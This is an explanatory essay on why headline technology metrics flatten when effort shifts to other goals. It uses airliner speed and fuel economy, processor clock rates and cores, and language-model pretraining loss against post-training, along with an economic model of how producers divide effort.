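# Headline metrics that flatten when engineering effort moves to another goal

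## What it means for a tracked figure to stall because effort moved

People outside an industry usually follow its progress through one number. That number was cruising speed for airliners, clock speed for processors, and megapixels for digital cameras. Such a number often climbs for years and then stops. This can happen because the technology has reached its limit, which is the natural conclusion, or because engineers went on improving the product in ways the number does not measure.

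The Boeing 707, a mainstay of jet travel in the 1960s, had a specified cruising speed of 525 knots. The airliners of 2009 cruised at between about 480 and 510 knots, according to MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* Meanwhile, the average amount of fuel new jets needed to carry a tonne one kilometre fell by 43% between 1970 and 2024, according to Hameed and Rutherford's *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft* (2025). Someone who tracked only speed would have seen a slight decline over four decades and missed the improvement in fuel use.

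Speed is the headline metric here, the single figure that outsiders use to follow a technology's progress. Fuel per tonne-kilometre is a companion metric, another measure of the same technology that may improve while the headline metric is flat. These labels depend on the audience, since an airline's accountants have presumably always watched fuel more closely than speed. A companion metric needs a definition before anyone can claim that the product got better. Hameed and Rutherford use two measures of fuel burn. Fuel per tonne-kilometre covers a whole flight from gate to gate, while the measure behind the International Civil Aviation Organization's emission standard covers only cruising flight and adjusts for cabin size. The two correlate strongly, but fuel per tonne-kilometre better represents aircraft that can carry a large payload.

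Redirected effort is money, staff or design freedom moved from improving one quality to improving another. Design freedom is the latitude designers have before their requirements fix a product's shape. Mark Drela, an aeronautics professor, points out in his answer for MIT School of Engineering that a slower aeroplane can have less sharply swept wings and so be smaller, lighter and cheaper. A manufacturer that accepts a lower speed for that reason has used its design freedom to improve economy, and it need not reassign any engineers to do so.

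A ceiling is a level that more effort of the known kinds either cannot exceed (a physical ceiling) or can exceed only at a cost nobody will pay (an economic one). A new method may lift a ceiling that was real for the old ones. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare present the usual picture of how a technology approaches a physical ceiling. It is an S-shaped curve of performance against effort, named after the management consultant Richard Foster. Gains come slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the design nears its limit.

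Most published trend charts have years, not effort, on the horizontal axis. The line therefore looks equally flat whether a technology has reached its ceiling or its engineers have stopped working on it. The lecturer recommends using the S-curve to raise questions, such as which measure of performance to plot, and warns against using it to forecast.

Effort can also stop without moving to another goal. The fuel figure for new jets has stagnated since 2020. The ICCT (the International Council on Clean Transportation, which published Hameed and Rutherford's paper) attributes this mainly to a sharp decline in new aircraft types. Certifications of new types peaked at six a year in the late 1990s and fell to fewer than one a year after 2020, as manufacturers preferred to put new engines on existing designs. This explanation doesn't require a physical ceiling, but it also doesn't identify another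 quality that gained from the change, and a claim of redirected effort has to include where the effort went.

### Rival explanations of a flat trend

A headline metric can flatten for reasons other than a voluntary change of priorities. The simplest is a physical limit. The MIT slides give the power of the wind as the limit on sailing ships, and no shipyard could have overcome that limit by spending more without changing the means of propulsion.

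Rising cost is harder to recognise because improvement is still possible. Each gain takes more money, fuel or material than the last, until somebody decides the next one isn't worth it. Drela's main explanation for the speed of airliners is an example. A faster aircraft uses more fuel per passenger-mile, and modern engines with large front fans are most efficient at lower speeds.

A figure may also stall because buyers don't want more of what it measures. *Technology Evolution* (2001), a paper on the management of innovation, notes that research on technological change has dealt far more with supply than with demand, so this explanation may get less attention than it deserves. It is also easy to misuse, because claiming that buyers have enough means making a forecast about uses that may not exist yet. When chip makers began to put many processor cores on one chip, some software companies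 asked why a word processor would ever need 128 of them. In *Confronting Parallelism*, a 2007 interview in HPCwire, the Berkeley computer scientist David Patterson compared such questions to the story of a patent examiner who quit in 1870 because everything important had been invented.

Regulation can hold a figure down even when engineers could improve it. Many countries banned supersonic flight over their land because of the noise of the sonic boom, a problem that Drela calls "pretty much a show-stopper" for supersonic transport. A costly failure can have a similar effect, because it may scare off investors for decades even if the goal was within reach. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* argues that this happened in the 1970s because the industry built large supersonic aircraft before it had the technology to make them efficient. Boom wants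 to sell a new supersonic airliner, so it has an interest in this explanation, which may still be correct.

Finally, a change in the mix of new products can create or hide a plateau in their average, even if no single product gets better or worse. Hameed and Rutherford note that the wide-bodied Boeing 747 visibly shifted the average fuel burn of new jets, because manufacturers had delivered only narrow-bodied ones before. They start their comparison in 1970 partly for that reason.

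### Redirected effort as a consequence

These explanations can be alternatives to one another, but redirected effort is often compatible with them, because engineers who can't make progress on one goal usually move to another.

In the standard example, chip makers in the 2000s stopped relying on higher clock speeds and put more cores on each chip, which looked like a new strategy from outside. Kurt Keutzer, a lead author of the Berkeley report *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research*, described the move as "actually a retreat from even greater challenges" in building conventional single processors, a remark his co-author John Shalf quoted in an interview with HPCwire. Effort did move to another goal, but it moved because of a limit. Boom Supersonic gives a similar account of fast airliners, in which a failure and then a ban ruled out higher speeds and the large manufacturers turned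 to efficiency.

When a headline metric stalls, the cause is often both a limit and redirected effort. It helps to look at the marginal return, the gain from one more unit of effort. Sometimes the return on the headline metric fell, and engineers left because their work was achieving little. In other cases the return on a different quality rose, and engineers moved to it even though the headline metric was as easy to improve as ever. Both histories can produce the same chart, with the headline metric flat and the other quality rising.

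What happens if priorities change back depends on why engineers left. If they left for a better opportunity, they should be able to resume progress on the headline metric about as easily as before. If they left because of an obstacle, it will still be there, and extra money will achieve little until somebody finds a way round it or, in the case of a ban, repeals it. Many real cases presumably involve both reasons. The new direction can also have limits. *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research* predicted that simply doubling the number of cores with each generation would bring diminishing returns at 16 or 32 processors.

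### Flat, falling and slowing figures

A falling figure has fewer likely explanations than a flat one, which fits nearly every explanation above. A ceiling stops a figure from rising but does not push it down, so when a product gets worse on its headline metric, somebody has probably traded some of that quality for another. A new rule or a new way of measuring can also cause the drop. The airliners of 2009, which were 3 to 9% slower than the 707, are a mild example.

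A figure that has only slowed is easy to mistake for one that has stopped. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (Preshing, 2012) compares benchmark scores for how fast processors work through a single sequence of instructions. The scores rose 28-fold between 1996 and 2004, or about 50% a year. Among the machines listed for the following years, the score rose nearly fourfold, from 8.1 in February 2004 to 31.7 in June 2011, or about 20% a year. The clock rates of those two machines were 3,200 and 2,900 MHz. The same processors therefore show a slight decline or continued growth, depending on the metric.

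Karl Rupp, who extended an older chart of processor trends, found that single-thread performance was still rising slowly while the number of cores grew fast. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) lists larger caches, more accurate branch prediction and greater memory bandwidth among the possible reasons for continued gains in whole systems.

All of this applies in reverse to a metric where lower is better. The ceiling becomes a floor, and a rise is the sign that somebody may have given something up. The main headline metric for language models is of this type.

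### Pretraining, loss and what comes after

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, the first stage of building the model, the developer runs a very large body of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. This takes a lot of compute, or calculation, which developers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

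Pretraining loss is the average prediction error of the pretrained model on text it has not seen. To obtain it, one takes the probability that the model gave to each token that in fact came next, takes the logarithm, reverses the sign and averages over the text:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens. A tutorial, *Understanding perplexity in language model evaluation*, gives an example with three words, to which a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61, and their average, the loss, is 1.17. If the model had given the last word 0.4 instead of 0.2, the loss would have been 0.94. Raising e to the power of the original loss gives a perplexity of 3.2, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were picking at random among about three words. Log-perplexity and cross-entropy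 loss are therefore other names for pretraining loss. OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 on its main test data, which is a perplexity of roughly 2.5 if the logarithm is the natural one.

The test text has to stay out of the training data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that a model trained on much of the internet has often been trained on public test questions or close variants of them, so a good score may reflect memory. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code as the test text, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

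Loss cannot reach zero, because a sentence can usually continue in more than one way and no predictor can know which way the writer chose. In OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that nobody knows the lowest attainable loss for its data, and he expects visible progress to slow as models approach that limit.

The metric also depends on how the developer splits text into tokens. If a model's errors on a 1,000-token document total 1,000, the loss per token is 1.0. If the same document is split into 900 longer tokens and the total error stays the same, the loss rises to 1.11, although the model predicts the document equally well. OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI commentator thezvi passes on a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

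Post-training is all training after pretraining. It includes reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers or actions. Developers have used reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which learn to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Pachocki describes post-training as a way to draw out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. He also grants that reasoning drastically increases capabilities without lowering the loss at all. A developer could therefore spend a year on reasoning and make a far more capable product, but have no improvement in pretraining loss to report.

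Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. Each request uses compute and makes the user wait, so a larger model may have a lower loss and still be a worse product if it is slow and expensive to run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a system that chooses between a quick response and longer thinking, so speed was plainly among its goals. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI concentrated on expanding post-training on a smaller model, and that GPT-5 therefore probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

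### The question about language models

The loss of OpenAI's pretrained models barely fell between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, while the finished products became much more capable. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A different view was common at the time. *AI Progress Shifts Beyond Raw Data and Computing Power*, published by PYMNTS in July 2025, reported that the gains from larger training runs were slowing as data and compute became scarcer and more expensive, and that reasoning methods were taking their place. On that account, developers turned to reasoning because scarcity and rising costs had limited what they could gain from more pretraining.

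The flat loss trend could have meant that models had reached a limit, or that work had gone into reasoning, cost and speed. The steep fall in loss that OpenAI reports for 2026 rules out an absolute limit at the earlier level. That fall alone does not rule out a limit on the methods of 2024, because new methods may have overcome it.

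## How producers divide effort among competing qualities

A headline metric can stop improving because it has reached a limit or because engineering effort is better spent elsewhere. A simple economic model makes the difference exact. In this model, a company makes vacuum cleaners and prints the suction power on the box, so suction (x) is the headline metric, but buyers also value quietness (y). The company has a fixed number of engineering teams, and each team can work on either quality.

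### The equal-returns condition

The value of putting one more team on suction depends on two numbers. The marginal return, m_x, is the amount of suction that the team would add. The other number, v_x, is what all the buyers together would pay for one more unit of suction. For quietness the corresponding numbers are m_y and v_y. When the company has divided its teams in the most profitable way,

v_x × m_x = v_y × m_y

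so the last team on suction adds as much value as the last team on quietness. If the last team on suction added $5 million and the last team on quietness added $8 million, the company could gain about $3 million by moving a team to quietness. It would go on moving teams until the difference disappeared, which normally happens because each extra team on a quality achieves less than the one before.

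Sometimes the company runs out of teams to move before the difference disappears. Work on suction stops entirely if even the first team on suction would add less value than the last team adds when all of them work on quietness. With m_x as the return on that first team and m_y as the return on that last one, the condition for a stall is

m_x / m_y < v_y / v_x

This compares two ratios, and it can hold when m_x is well above zero and no lower than before.

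Four changes can push the company towards a stall. First, suction may become harder to improve, which lowers m_x. This is the only one of the four that resembles a ceiling. Second, buyers may lose interest in extra suction, which lowers v_x. Third, quietness may become more valuable, which raises v_y. A higher fuel price similarly makes an engine's fuel economy more valuable, and a legal minimum acts like a very high v_y until the product meets it. Fourth, a new material or method may let each team add more quietness, which raises m_y.

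All of this assumes that teams are scarce. If the company could hire as many good engineers as it liked at the going wage, it would add teams to each quality until the last one barely paid for itself. A new opportunity to make the product quieter would not take engineers away from improving suction. Redirected effort is most plausible where the company can't quickly get more of something that both qualities need, such as experienced staff, test equipment, or space and weight inside the product.

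### An example with numbers

Suppose the company has ten teams, and buyers value a point of suction and a point of quietness equally. The first team to work on suction in a given year adds 12 points, the next adds 11, the next 10 and so on. Quietness is harder to improve, so the first team to work on it adds 6 points, the next 5 and so on. The company does best with eight teams on suction and two on quietness, because the last team on each then adds 5 points. Suction grows by 68 points a year and quietness by 11.

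Now a supplier invents a sound-absorbing material. With it, the first team on quietness can add 24 points a year, the next 23, and the tenth 15. Even the tenth team adds more than the 12 points the first team on suction could, so the company moves everyone to quietness. Suction had been improving by 68 points a year and now stops improving, although a team that went back to it could add as much as before.

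| Situation | Teams on suction | Teams on quietness | Yearly gain in suction | Yearly gain in quietness | Points added by the last team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | 8 | 2 | 68 | 11 | 5 |
| A modest new material (first team adds 14) | 4 | 6 | 42 | 69 | 9 |
| The new material described above | 0 | 10 | 0 | 195 | 15 |
| No new material, but suction hits a limit | 0 | 6 | 0 | 21 | 1 |

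Suction stops improving after both the invention and the limit, but the last team's contribution differs. After the invention, that team adds 15 points instead of 5. At the limit, it adds only 1, because the company has moved teams to work that wasn't worth doing earlier, and four teams have nothing useful to do. Tests for a ceiling therefore need some information about returns as well as the trend in x.

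For a metric to stop improving completely, there must also be another quality that keeps benefiting as much more effort goes into it. If buyers came to value suction half as much and nothing else changed, the company would move only one or two teams to quietness, because further work on quietness soon achieves little. Suction would still grow by about 60 points a year.

### Choosing a design and steering research

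The company could also make a quieter machine tomorrow by running the motor more slowly, but the machine would lose some suction. The best combinations of suction and quietness that the company can build with today's technology form a trade-off frontier. Running the motor more slowly moves the design along this frontier, which takes a design decision but no new technology. The equal-returns condition applies here too. In the best design, buyers value one more unit of quietness exactly as much as the suction the company would have to give up for it.

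Research shifts the frontier, so the company can offer more of one quality without losing any of the other. The managers who direct research decide which way the frontier moves. If they devote all research to quietness, suction stops rising but doesn't fall, because the engineers still know how to build last year's machine. A design decision, by contrast, can lower suction at once, and the company can reverse it in the next model.

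The two kinds of decision also interact. Designers can run a quieter motor faster until it is as loud as the old one, so research on quietness may give buyers extra suction instead. The products on sale therefore don't directly show what researchers were trying to improve. Christopher Knittel deals with this problem in his estimate of the frontier for American cars by separating what designers could have built from what they chose to build.

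### Where the theory comes from

The idea that a product is a bundle of qualities goes back to Lancaster's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966), which proposed that people want goods for their characteristics and not for themselves. The idea that prices influence what people invent is older. In 1932, John Hicks argued that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention", particularly invention that saves on whatever has become expensive. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins quote this passage in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1999) as the origin of what economists now call induced innovation.

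Hicks was writing about labour and capital, and much of the later theory has kept to that subject. Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, a lecture at MIT, sets out a model in which companies can invent machines for skilled workers or for unskilled workers. A type of machine is more profitable to invent if the goods made with it sell at a higher price, or if more workers can use it. In long-run balance,

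η_L × V_L = η_H × V_H

where η is the number of new machines that one unit of research spending yields, V is the value of the patent on one of them, and L and H stand for unskilled and skilled labour. This is the equal-returns condition with η in place of the marginal return and V in place of what buyers would pay.

In the lecture's model, if the two kinds of technology start out of balance, companies invent only the kind that has fallen behind until the balance returns. Invention of the other kind stops completely in the meantime, so a metric that tracks it would flatten even though the model has no ceiling. The stop is this abrupt partly because doubling research spending always doubles the number of machines invented. With diminishing returns, as in the vacuum cleaner example, companies would often slow one kind of work without ending it.

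Acemoglu also describes a version with a fixed number of scientists, in which past inventions of one kind can make further inventions of that kind easier. Effort that has moved to y may then stay there after the original reason for moving has gone, because y has become the easier quality to improve. *Green innovation and the transition toward a clean economy* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for this, reporting path dependence in companies' choice between green and dirty innovation.

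Medicine provides more evidence that innovation follows profit. In *Directed Technological Change*, Acemoglu (2016) cites Finkelstein's finding that government demand for vaccines led to more clinical trials. He also cites his own finding with Linn that regulators approved more drugs in categories where population changes had raised demand. These studies support the claim that a larger market attracts effort, but they don't establish that the effort came at the expense of something else.

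### When buyers have enough

The example assumed that a point of suction was always worth the same to buyers, but in practice each additional point is probably worth less to them. The management scholar Clayton Christensen built an influential theory on this idea, using the history of disk drives. He chose that industry because its products changed so quickly, and his *How Can Great Firms Fail?* repeats a friend's comparison of disk-drive companies to the fruit flies that geneticists study.

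Summarist's *Performance Provided, Market Demand, and the Product Life Cycle*, a summary of one of Christensen's chapters, reports that 3.5-inch drives had enough capacity for desktop computers by 1988. Customers began to value small size more than additional capacity, even though 3.5-inch drives were more expensive than 5.25-inch ones. Competition later moved to reliability. The summary also describes a proposed general sequence in which companies compete first on what the product can do, then on reliability, then convenience and finally price.

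In the model, v_x drops sharply once x passes the level that buyers can use, which makes effort on any other quality relatively more attractive. Disk drives don't fit the pattern of a stalled metric well, though, because buyers' needs grew and capacity kept rising for decades. Christensen's history is evidence that buyers changed what they would pay extra for, which is only one of the steps towards a stall.

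### Air conditioners, energy prices and labels

Household appliances allow a more precise test, because both their purchase prices and the prices of the energy they use are on record. Newell and colleagues gathered data on 735 room air conditioners on sale between 1958 and 1993, 275 central air conditioners from 1967 to 1988, and 415 gas water heaters from 1962 to 1993. Most of the data came from the catalogues of the retailer Sears, which listed each model's features and actual selling price. They divided each price by an index of manufacturers' costs for labour, capital and materials, and treated the result as the real cost of making the model. This measure is fair only if profit margins stayed roughly constant.

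They then estimated the trade-off frontier and how it changed over time. For a central air conditioner it has the form

ln k = a + b₁ ln f + b₂ ln c

where k is the real cost of the model, f is the energy it uses per hour and c is its cooling capacity. The equation for room air conditioners also allows for the number of fan speeds, and the one for water heaters includes the size of the tank. The number b₁ is negative, because a model that uses less energy costs more to make. In 1975, a 10% cut in energy use added about 4% to the cost of a room air conditioner, 12% to that of a central one and 40% to that of a water heater.

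With these figures, the equal-returns condition implies that someone buying a room air conditioner should pay for more efficiency until cutting the lifetime energy bill by another 10% saves only 4% of the purchase price. At that point the bill, discounted to the date of purchase, is about 40% of the price. If electricity prices rise, the bill exceeds that level and a more efficient model becomes the better buy.

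Manufacturers can respond to higher energy prices by offering more efficient models from the same frontier, but research can also change the frontier. When a falls, models can be both cheaper and more efficient, while a change in b₁ alters the extra cost of efficiency. To find out what drove these changes, the study let a and b₁ vary with time, with the price of energy three years earlier and, for room air conditioners and water heaters, with the efficiency standards in a 1987 federal law.

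Neither energy prices nor standards had a statistically significant effect on the overall rate of progress. Energy prices did affect the direction of progress for room air conditioners and, less certainly, for central ones. A 10% rise in energy prices reduced the extra cost of efficiency in room air conditioners by roughly a tenth. No such effect appeared for water heaters.

The average room air conditioner in the catalogue became much cheaper and slightly more efficient between 1960 and 1980. Between 1980 and 1990 it became much more efficient and only slightly cheaper. Anyone who followed only the price would have thought progress slowed in the 1980s.

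The study also simulated the years from 1973 to 1993 twice, once with actual energy prices and once with prices fixed at their 1973 level. Relative to manufacturers' costs, the price of electricity rose by 24% and the price of natural gas by 69% over the period. A similar comparison isolated the effect of the standards. The table gives each contribution in percentage points, with its share of the total in brackets.

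| | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners (to 1988) | Gas water heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rise in energy efficiency | 29.7% | 58.9% | 11.2% |
| Due to energy prices | 8.2 (28%) | 16.1 (27%) | 5.1 (46%) |
| Due to standards | 7.1 (24%) | no standards yet | 7.6 (68%) |
| Due to neither | 12.7 (43%) | 36.8 (62%) | −1.1 (−10%) |

Higher energy prices thus account for between a quarter and a half of the improvement. The estimates are rough (the 8.2 points for room air conditioners have a standard error of 5.0), and the parts don't add up to the total because the model is not linear. The last row covers improvement the authors could not trace to prices or standards, and they suspect some of it came from causes such as government-funded research. The standards seem to have worked mainly by removing the least efficient models from sale.

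The table has no row for energy labels because both simulations assume that labelling went ahead as it did. The labels' effect appears in how strongly the range of models responded to energy prices. In theory, that response should equal 1. For room air conditioners, it is estimated at about zero before labels and 1.2 afterwards. For water heaters, it rose only from 0.3 to 0.6, with wide margins of error. That rise is also dated from 1977, although labels did not become compulsory until 1980.

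Central air conditioners make the effect of labels still harder to judge, since they responded fully to energy prices (1.4) before they had any labels. The study's tentative explanation is that buyers take more care over such a large purchase. If labels did cause the change in room air conditioners, they did it by raising v_y, because a buyer who can't compare running costs won't pay more for a model with lower ones. This could have happened without any change in the technology or the price of electricity.

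### Producers who do not optimise

Few companies work out the marginal return on every team. Managers set targets, copy rivals and protect their own departments. A motor specialist may also be of little use on sound insulation. Many companies probably satisfice, meaning they settle for a good enough result and look for a better one only when something goes wrong.

Newell and colleagues point out that if companies satisfice, any economic shock might stimulate innovation in general. Their own results are weak evidence against this, because higher energy prices changed the direction of progress for some products but had no clear effect on the overall rate. The simple theory predicts that if the average model on sale is the best one for a typical buyer, its efficiency will follow every shift and tilt of the estimated frontier one for one. The estimates don't consistently support this. Newell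 and colleagues suggest that the average model may be a poor stand-in for what a typical buyer wants, and that shifts and tilts were hard to tell apart because they tended to occur together.

Christensen's argument also counts against the idea that companies optimise precisely. He argued that established companies often keep improving a product beyond what their customers can use, which a company that balanced its returns would not do. He did not blame this on incompetence, and told strategy+business in an interview that he had too much respect for managers to believe press accounts that blamed stupid management for the fall of successful companies.

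These objections still allow a weaker claim, that effort tends to move towards the qualities on which it earns more, either because managers notice what sells or because competitors who noticed it take their customers. Producers don't have to calculate anything for this to happen. The claim is enough to predict which way effort will move after a change in prices, laws or technology, but not how far or when. Even a well-run company takes time to respond, and Newell and colleagues put the cycle for introducing new appliance models at three years or more.

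The weaker claim gives no reason to think that a stall reflects a wise choice. Even a producer that optimised perfectly would be maximising profit, which doesn't account for harms such as pollution. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) presents what he calls suggestive evidence that markets substantially misdirect technology in industrial automation, health care and energy.

The model also makes circular reasoning easy. Anyone who sees effort move from x to y can always conclude that y must have become more rewarding, so the model can fit any stall. Explaining a particular stall requires evidence of changed returns or values that doesn't come from the stall itself, such as a jump in the price of fuel, a new law, or an invention with a known date.

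## Why jet airliners got more economical and not faster

Engineers usually give an airliner's speed as a Mach number, its speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it. At cruising altitude, Mach 1 is about 574 knots, or 1,060 km/h. The Boeing 787 cruises at Mach 0.85, according to Tech Briefs' *Supercritical Wing Design Cuts Billions in Fuel Costs*, and the Boeing 747 and Airbus A350 cruise at about the same speed. *Fuel efficiency of commercial aircraft* (Peeters, Middel and Hoolhorst, 2005) uses Mach 0.84 for the Boeing 777. The Boeing 707's specified speed of 525 knots is about Mach 0.87 at 25,000 feet and 0.91 at 36,000 feet. The 525 knots is probably the 707's fastest cruising speed, not its most economical one, so airliners may have slowed down even less since the 1960s than the specifications suggest.

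The Convair 990, which entered production in 1961, was faster than most of its successors. It cruised at about Mach 0.91, according to *Convair 990*, an archived encyclopedia article, and had large streamlined pods on its wings to reduce drag at that speed. AirlineRatings' *The Need For Speed (Or Not)* says it cut 45 minutes from a flight across the United States. Few airlines wanted it. Zheng and Rutherford (2020), in an earlier edition of the ICCT's fuel study, count only 98 deliveries of Convair jets of all models, against more than 19,000 Boeings. But Plane & Pilot's *Convair 990* attributes the poor US sales mainly to the plane's unusual engines, which airlines considered uneconomical, so the 990's failure is weak evidence of how much airlines valued speed.

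### What speed costs in fuel

Air speeds up as it passes over the top of a wing, so some of it can reach the speed of sound while the aircraft is flying well below that speed. The flight speed at which this first happens is the critical Mach number. Above the critical Mach number, a pocket of supersonic air forms over the wing and ends in a shock wave, where the air abruptly slows and its pressure jumps (Mason, 2006, *Transonic Aerodynamics of Airfoils and Wings*). The shock wave produces drag directly, and adds more by thickening the layer of slow air next to the wing's surface.

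As the aircraft goes faster, the shock gets stronger and drag begins to rise steeply. Mason places the start of this rise at the speed where an extra 0.01 of Mach number adds about 0.001 to the drag coefficient. An airliner's drag coefficient in cruise is typically around 0.03, so that small gain in speed raises it by about 3%, and the next 0.01 raises it by more. Sweeping the wings back moves the steep rise to a higher speed, but it makes the aircraft heavier.

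The Breguet range equation connects drag to fuel:

R = (V / c) × (L / D) × ln(W₁ / W₂)

R is the distance flown, V is the speed, and L/D is the ratio of lift to drag. The engines' fuel consumption, c, is the weight of fuel they burn per hour for each unit of thrust. W₁ and W₂ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise, so the difference between them is the weight of the fuel burned. The equation includes a logarithm because the aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel and so needs less lift.

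A higher cruise speed (V) increases range if nothing else changes, because the engines run for fewer hours on the same trip. This is why jets cruise as fast as they do. But the gain shrinks or disappears once the extra speed lowers the lift-to-drag ratio (L/D).

A hypothetical airliner weighs 100 tonnes at the end of a 10,000 km flight. It cruises at 900 km/h (about Mach 0.85) with an L/D of 18, and its engines burn 0.55 kg of fuel per hour for each kilogram of thrust. The equation gives 40.4 tonnes of fuel. At 1,000 km/h (about Mach 0.94) with the same L/D, it would need only 35.7 tonnes. But if the shock waves cut L/D to 14.5, it would need 46.1 tonnes, 14% more than at 900 km/h. Flying at the higher speed saves fuel only if L/D stays above 16.2, a loss of less than a tenth.

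The example favors the faster aircraft, because c also tends to rise with speed, especially in engines with large fans. Better engines were the main source of later fuel savings. Peeters and colleagues cite an earlier study that attributes 69% of the improvement in jets' fuel efficiency between 1960 and 2000 to engines, 27% to aerodynamics and none to lighter structures.

### The same technology as more speed or less fuel

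In the late 1960s, Richard Whitcomb of NASA developed the supercritical wing, which has a flatter top than earlier wings and gives more lift with a weaker shock. Designers could use it to build airliners that flew faster before drag climbed, or they could keep the old speed and make the wing thicker and less swept, which saves fuel.

The first version of the wing, which NASA tested on a converted fighter, suited cruising at Mach 0.98. NASA's *F-8 Supercritical Wing* reports that airlines lost interest in such speeds after the oil embargo of October 1973, and that Whitcomb then reshaped the wing for economy. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives more weight to aircraft designers, who studied NASA's results after a 1972 conference and decided to stay at around Mach 0.8. Expensive oil may therefore have reinforced a choice some designers had already made.

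Boeing offered its customers a similar choice 30 years later. In March 2001 it announced the Sonic Cruiser, a 200- to 250-seat aircraft designed to fly at Mach 0.95 to 0.98. HeraldNet's *Boeing boasts of Sonic Cruiser’s speed, efficiency* reports that Boeing kept it below the speed of sound because going faster would have strained the engines and used too much fuel. Supersonic airliners had already proved more expensive to fly. Boeing expected passengers to pay extra for the time saved. FlightGlobal's *The impact of the so-called sonic cruiser could be more far reaching* reports a comparison with Japan's bullet trains, which drew business travellers away from slower trains despite a 30% higher fare.

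Boeing's engineers judged the Sonic Cruiser against a conventional reference design, which they kept up to date with the same advanced structures and systems. Norris, who covered the project for the magazine Flight International, reported that the reference design would burn about 10% less fuel than the Sonic Cruiser, and 17 to 20% less per passenger than the Boeing 767-300 then in service.

In 2002, Boeing offered around 20 airlines a choice between two designs. One, the Sonic Cruiser, would fly 15 to 20% faster, and the other would fly at the usual speed and burn "quite a bit less fuel", as project manager Walt Gillette told Norris. At a meeting that October, no airline gave the extra speed a high rating. Boeing dropped the Sonic Cruiser in December. Alan Mulally, the head of its airliner division, said the "vast majority of resources" would move to the efficient design, Norris reported.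 That design became the 7E7 and later the 787.

Boeing's 2002 switch from the Sonic Cruiser to a more economical aircraft is a documented case of engineering effort moving to another goal. Much of the earlier work carried over to the new aircraft. The Seattle Times' *Boeing to scrap Sonic Cruiser in shift from faster to cheaper* (2002) noted that nearly all of the nine suppliers Boeing had signed up for the Sonic Cruiser were experts in lightweight composites, which the new aircraft also needed.

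Boeing's figures imply that the Sonic Cruiser would have used roughly 8 to 11% less fuel per passenger than the 767. The new technology could therefore have given airlines an aircraft both faster and more economical than the 767, but they preferred to use the whole improvement to save fuel. These are Boeing's projections for an aircraft it never built, however, and *Boeing jumps ship, opts for cruiser* (The Irish Times, 2001) reported that the Sonic Cruiser would burn 20% more fuel than a 747.

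The airlines' finances explain much of the decision to drop the Sonic Cruiser. US airlines lost more than $7 billion in 2001, the year of the September 11 attacks, and business travellers were flying less and paying cut-rate fares. Drag near Mach 1 had not changed, but speed had become worth less to the airlines. A year before the decision, several airline chiefs had praised the aircraft, and Richard Branson of Virgin Atlantic had said he expected to order between three and six. Their praise did not commit them to buying, so they might have backed out anyway. The analyst Richard Aboulafia told The Seattle Times that the economics mattered more than the remaining doubts about the technology, because airlines now wanted "a bus with wings".

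### Three measures of fuel use

How much airlines gained from choosing fuel economy over speed depends on the measure. Fuel per seat-kilometre is the easiest to understand, but it varies with the seating layout (a Boeing 777-200 can hold 305 or 440 seats) and ignores freight. Fuel per tonne-kilometre includes both passengers and freight. Stretched versions of existing aircraft score better on it because a longer cabin usually increases payload by a larger percentage than fuel use.

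The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) wanted a measure of technology that didn't depend on how much an aircraft can carry or how far. Its metric value is

MV = average of (1 / SAR) / RGF^0.24

where SAR is the distance flown in cruise per kilogram of fuel, averaged over three aircraft weights, and RGF is roughly the floor area of the cabin. ICAO's standard sets a limit on this value that is stricter for lighter aircraft. A manufacturer that saves weight therefore has to meet a tougher limit, which cancels part of the benefit.

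None of these measures counts a shorter flight time as an improvement. Hameed and Rutherford note that a higher design speed usually increases fuel use per tonne-kilometre. An industry that traded some speed for lower fuel use would therefore appear to make technical progress on fuel, even without any improvement in technology.

The ICCT's researchers take a list of the new jets delivered each year and match each type to one of 161 aircraft in a simulation program. They give it standard seating and fly it over nine combinations of distance and load. The yearly average gives more weight to types that sold in large numbers and burn more fuel. The simulated aircraft cruise near their most economical speed, so the series leaves out any fuel airlines save by flying the same aircraft more slowly. The researchers also assume that a type doesn't improve while it is in production.

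### The last piston airliners

The ICCT series begins with jets, which makes the fuel record look better than an earlier start would. Peeters and colleagues compared four piston-engine propeller airliners of the 1950s with two early versions of the Boeing 707 and five modern jets. They assumed each aircraft flew as far as it could with a full load, and divided the fuel used by the distance and the number of seats.

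By this method, with each aircraft holding as many seats as it could, the Lockheed L-1649A of 1956 used 20.5 grams of fuel per seat-kilometre, the Boeing 707-320 of 1959 used 50.5, and the Boeing 777-200 of 1995 used 20.8. The study concludes that the last piston airliners were about as economical as the average jet flying in 2005, and at least twice as economical as the first jets.

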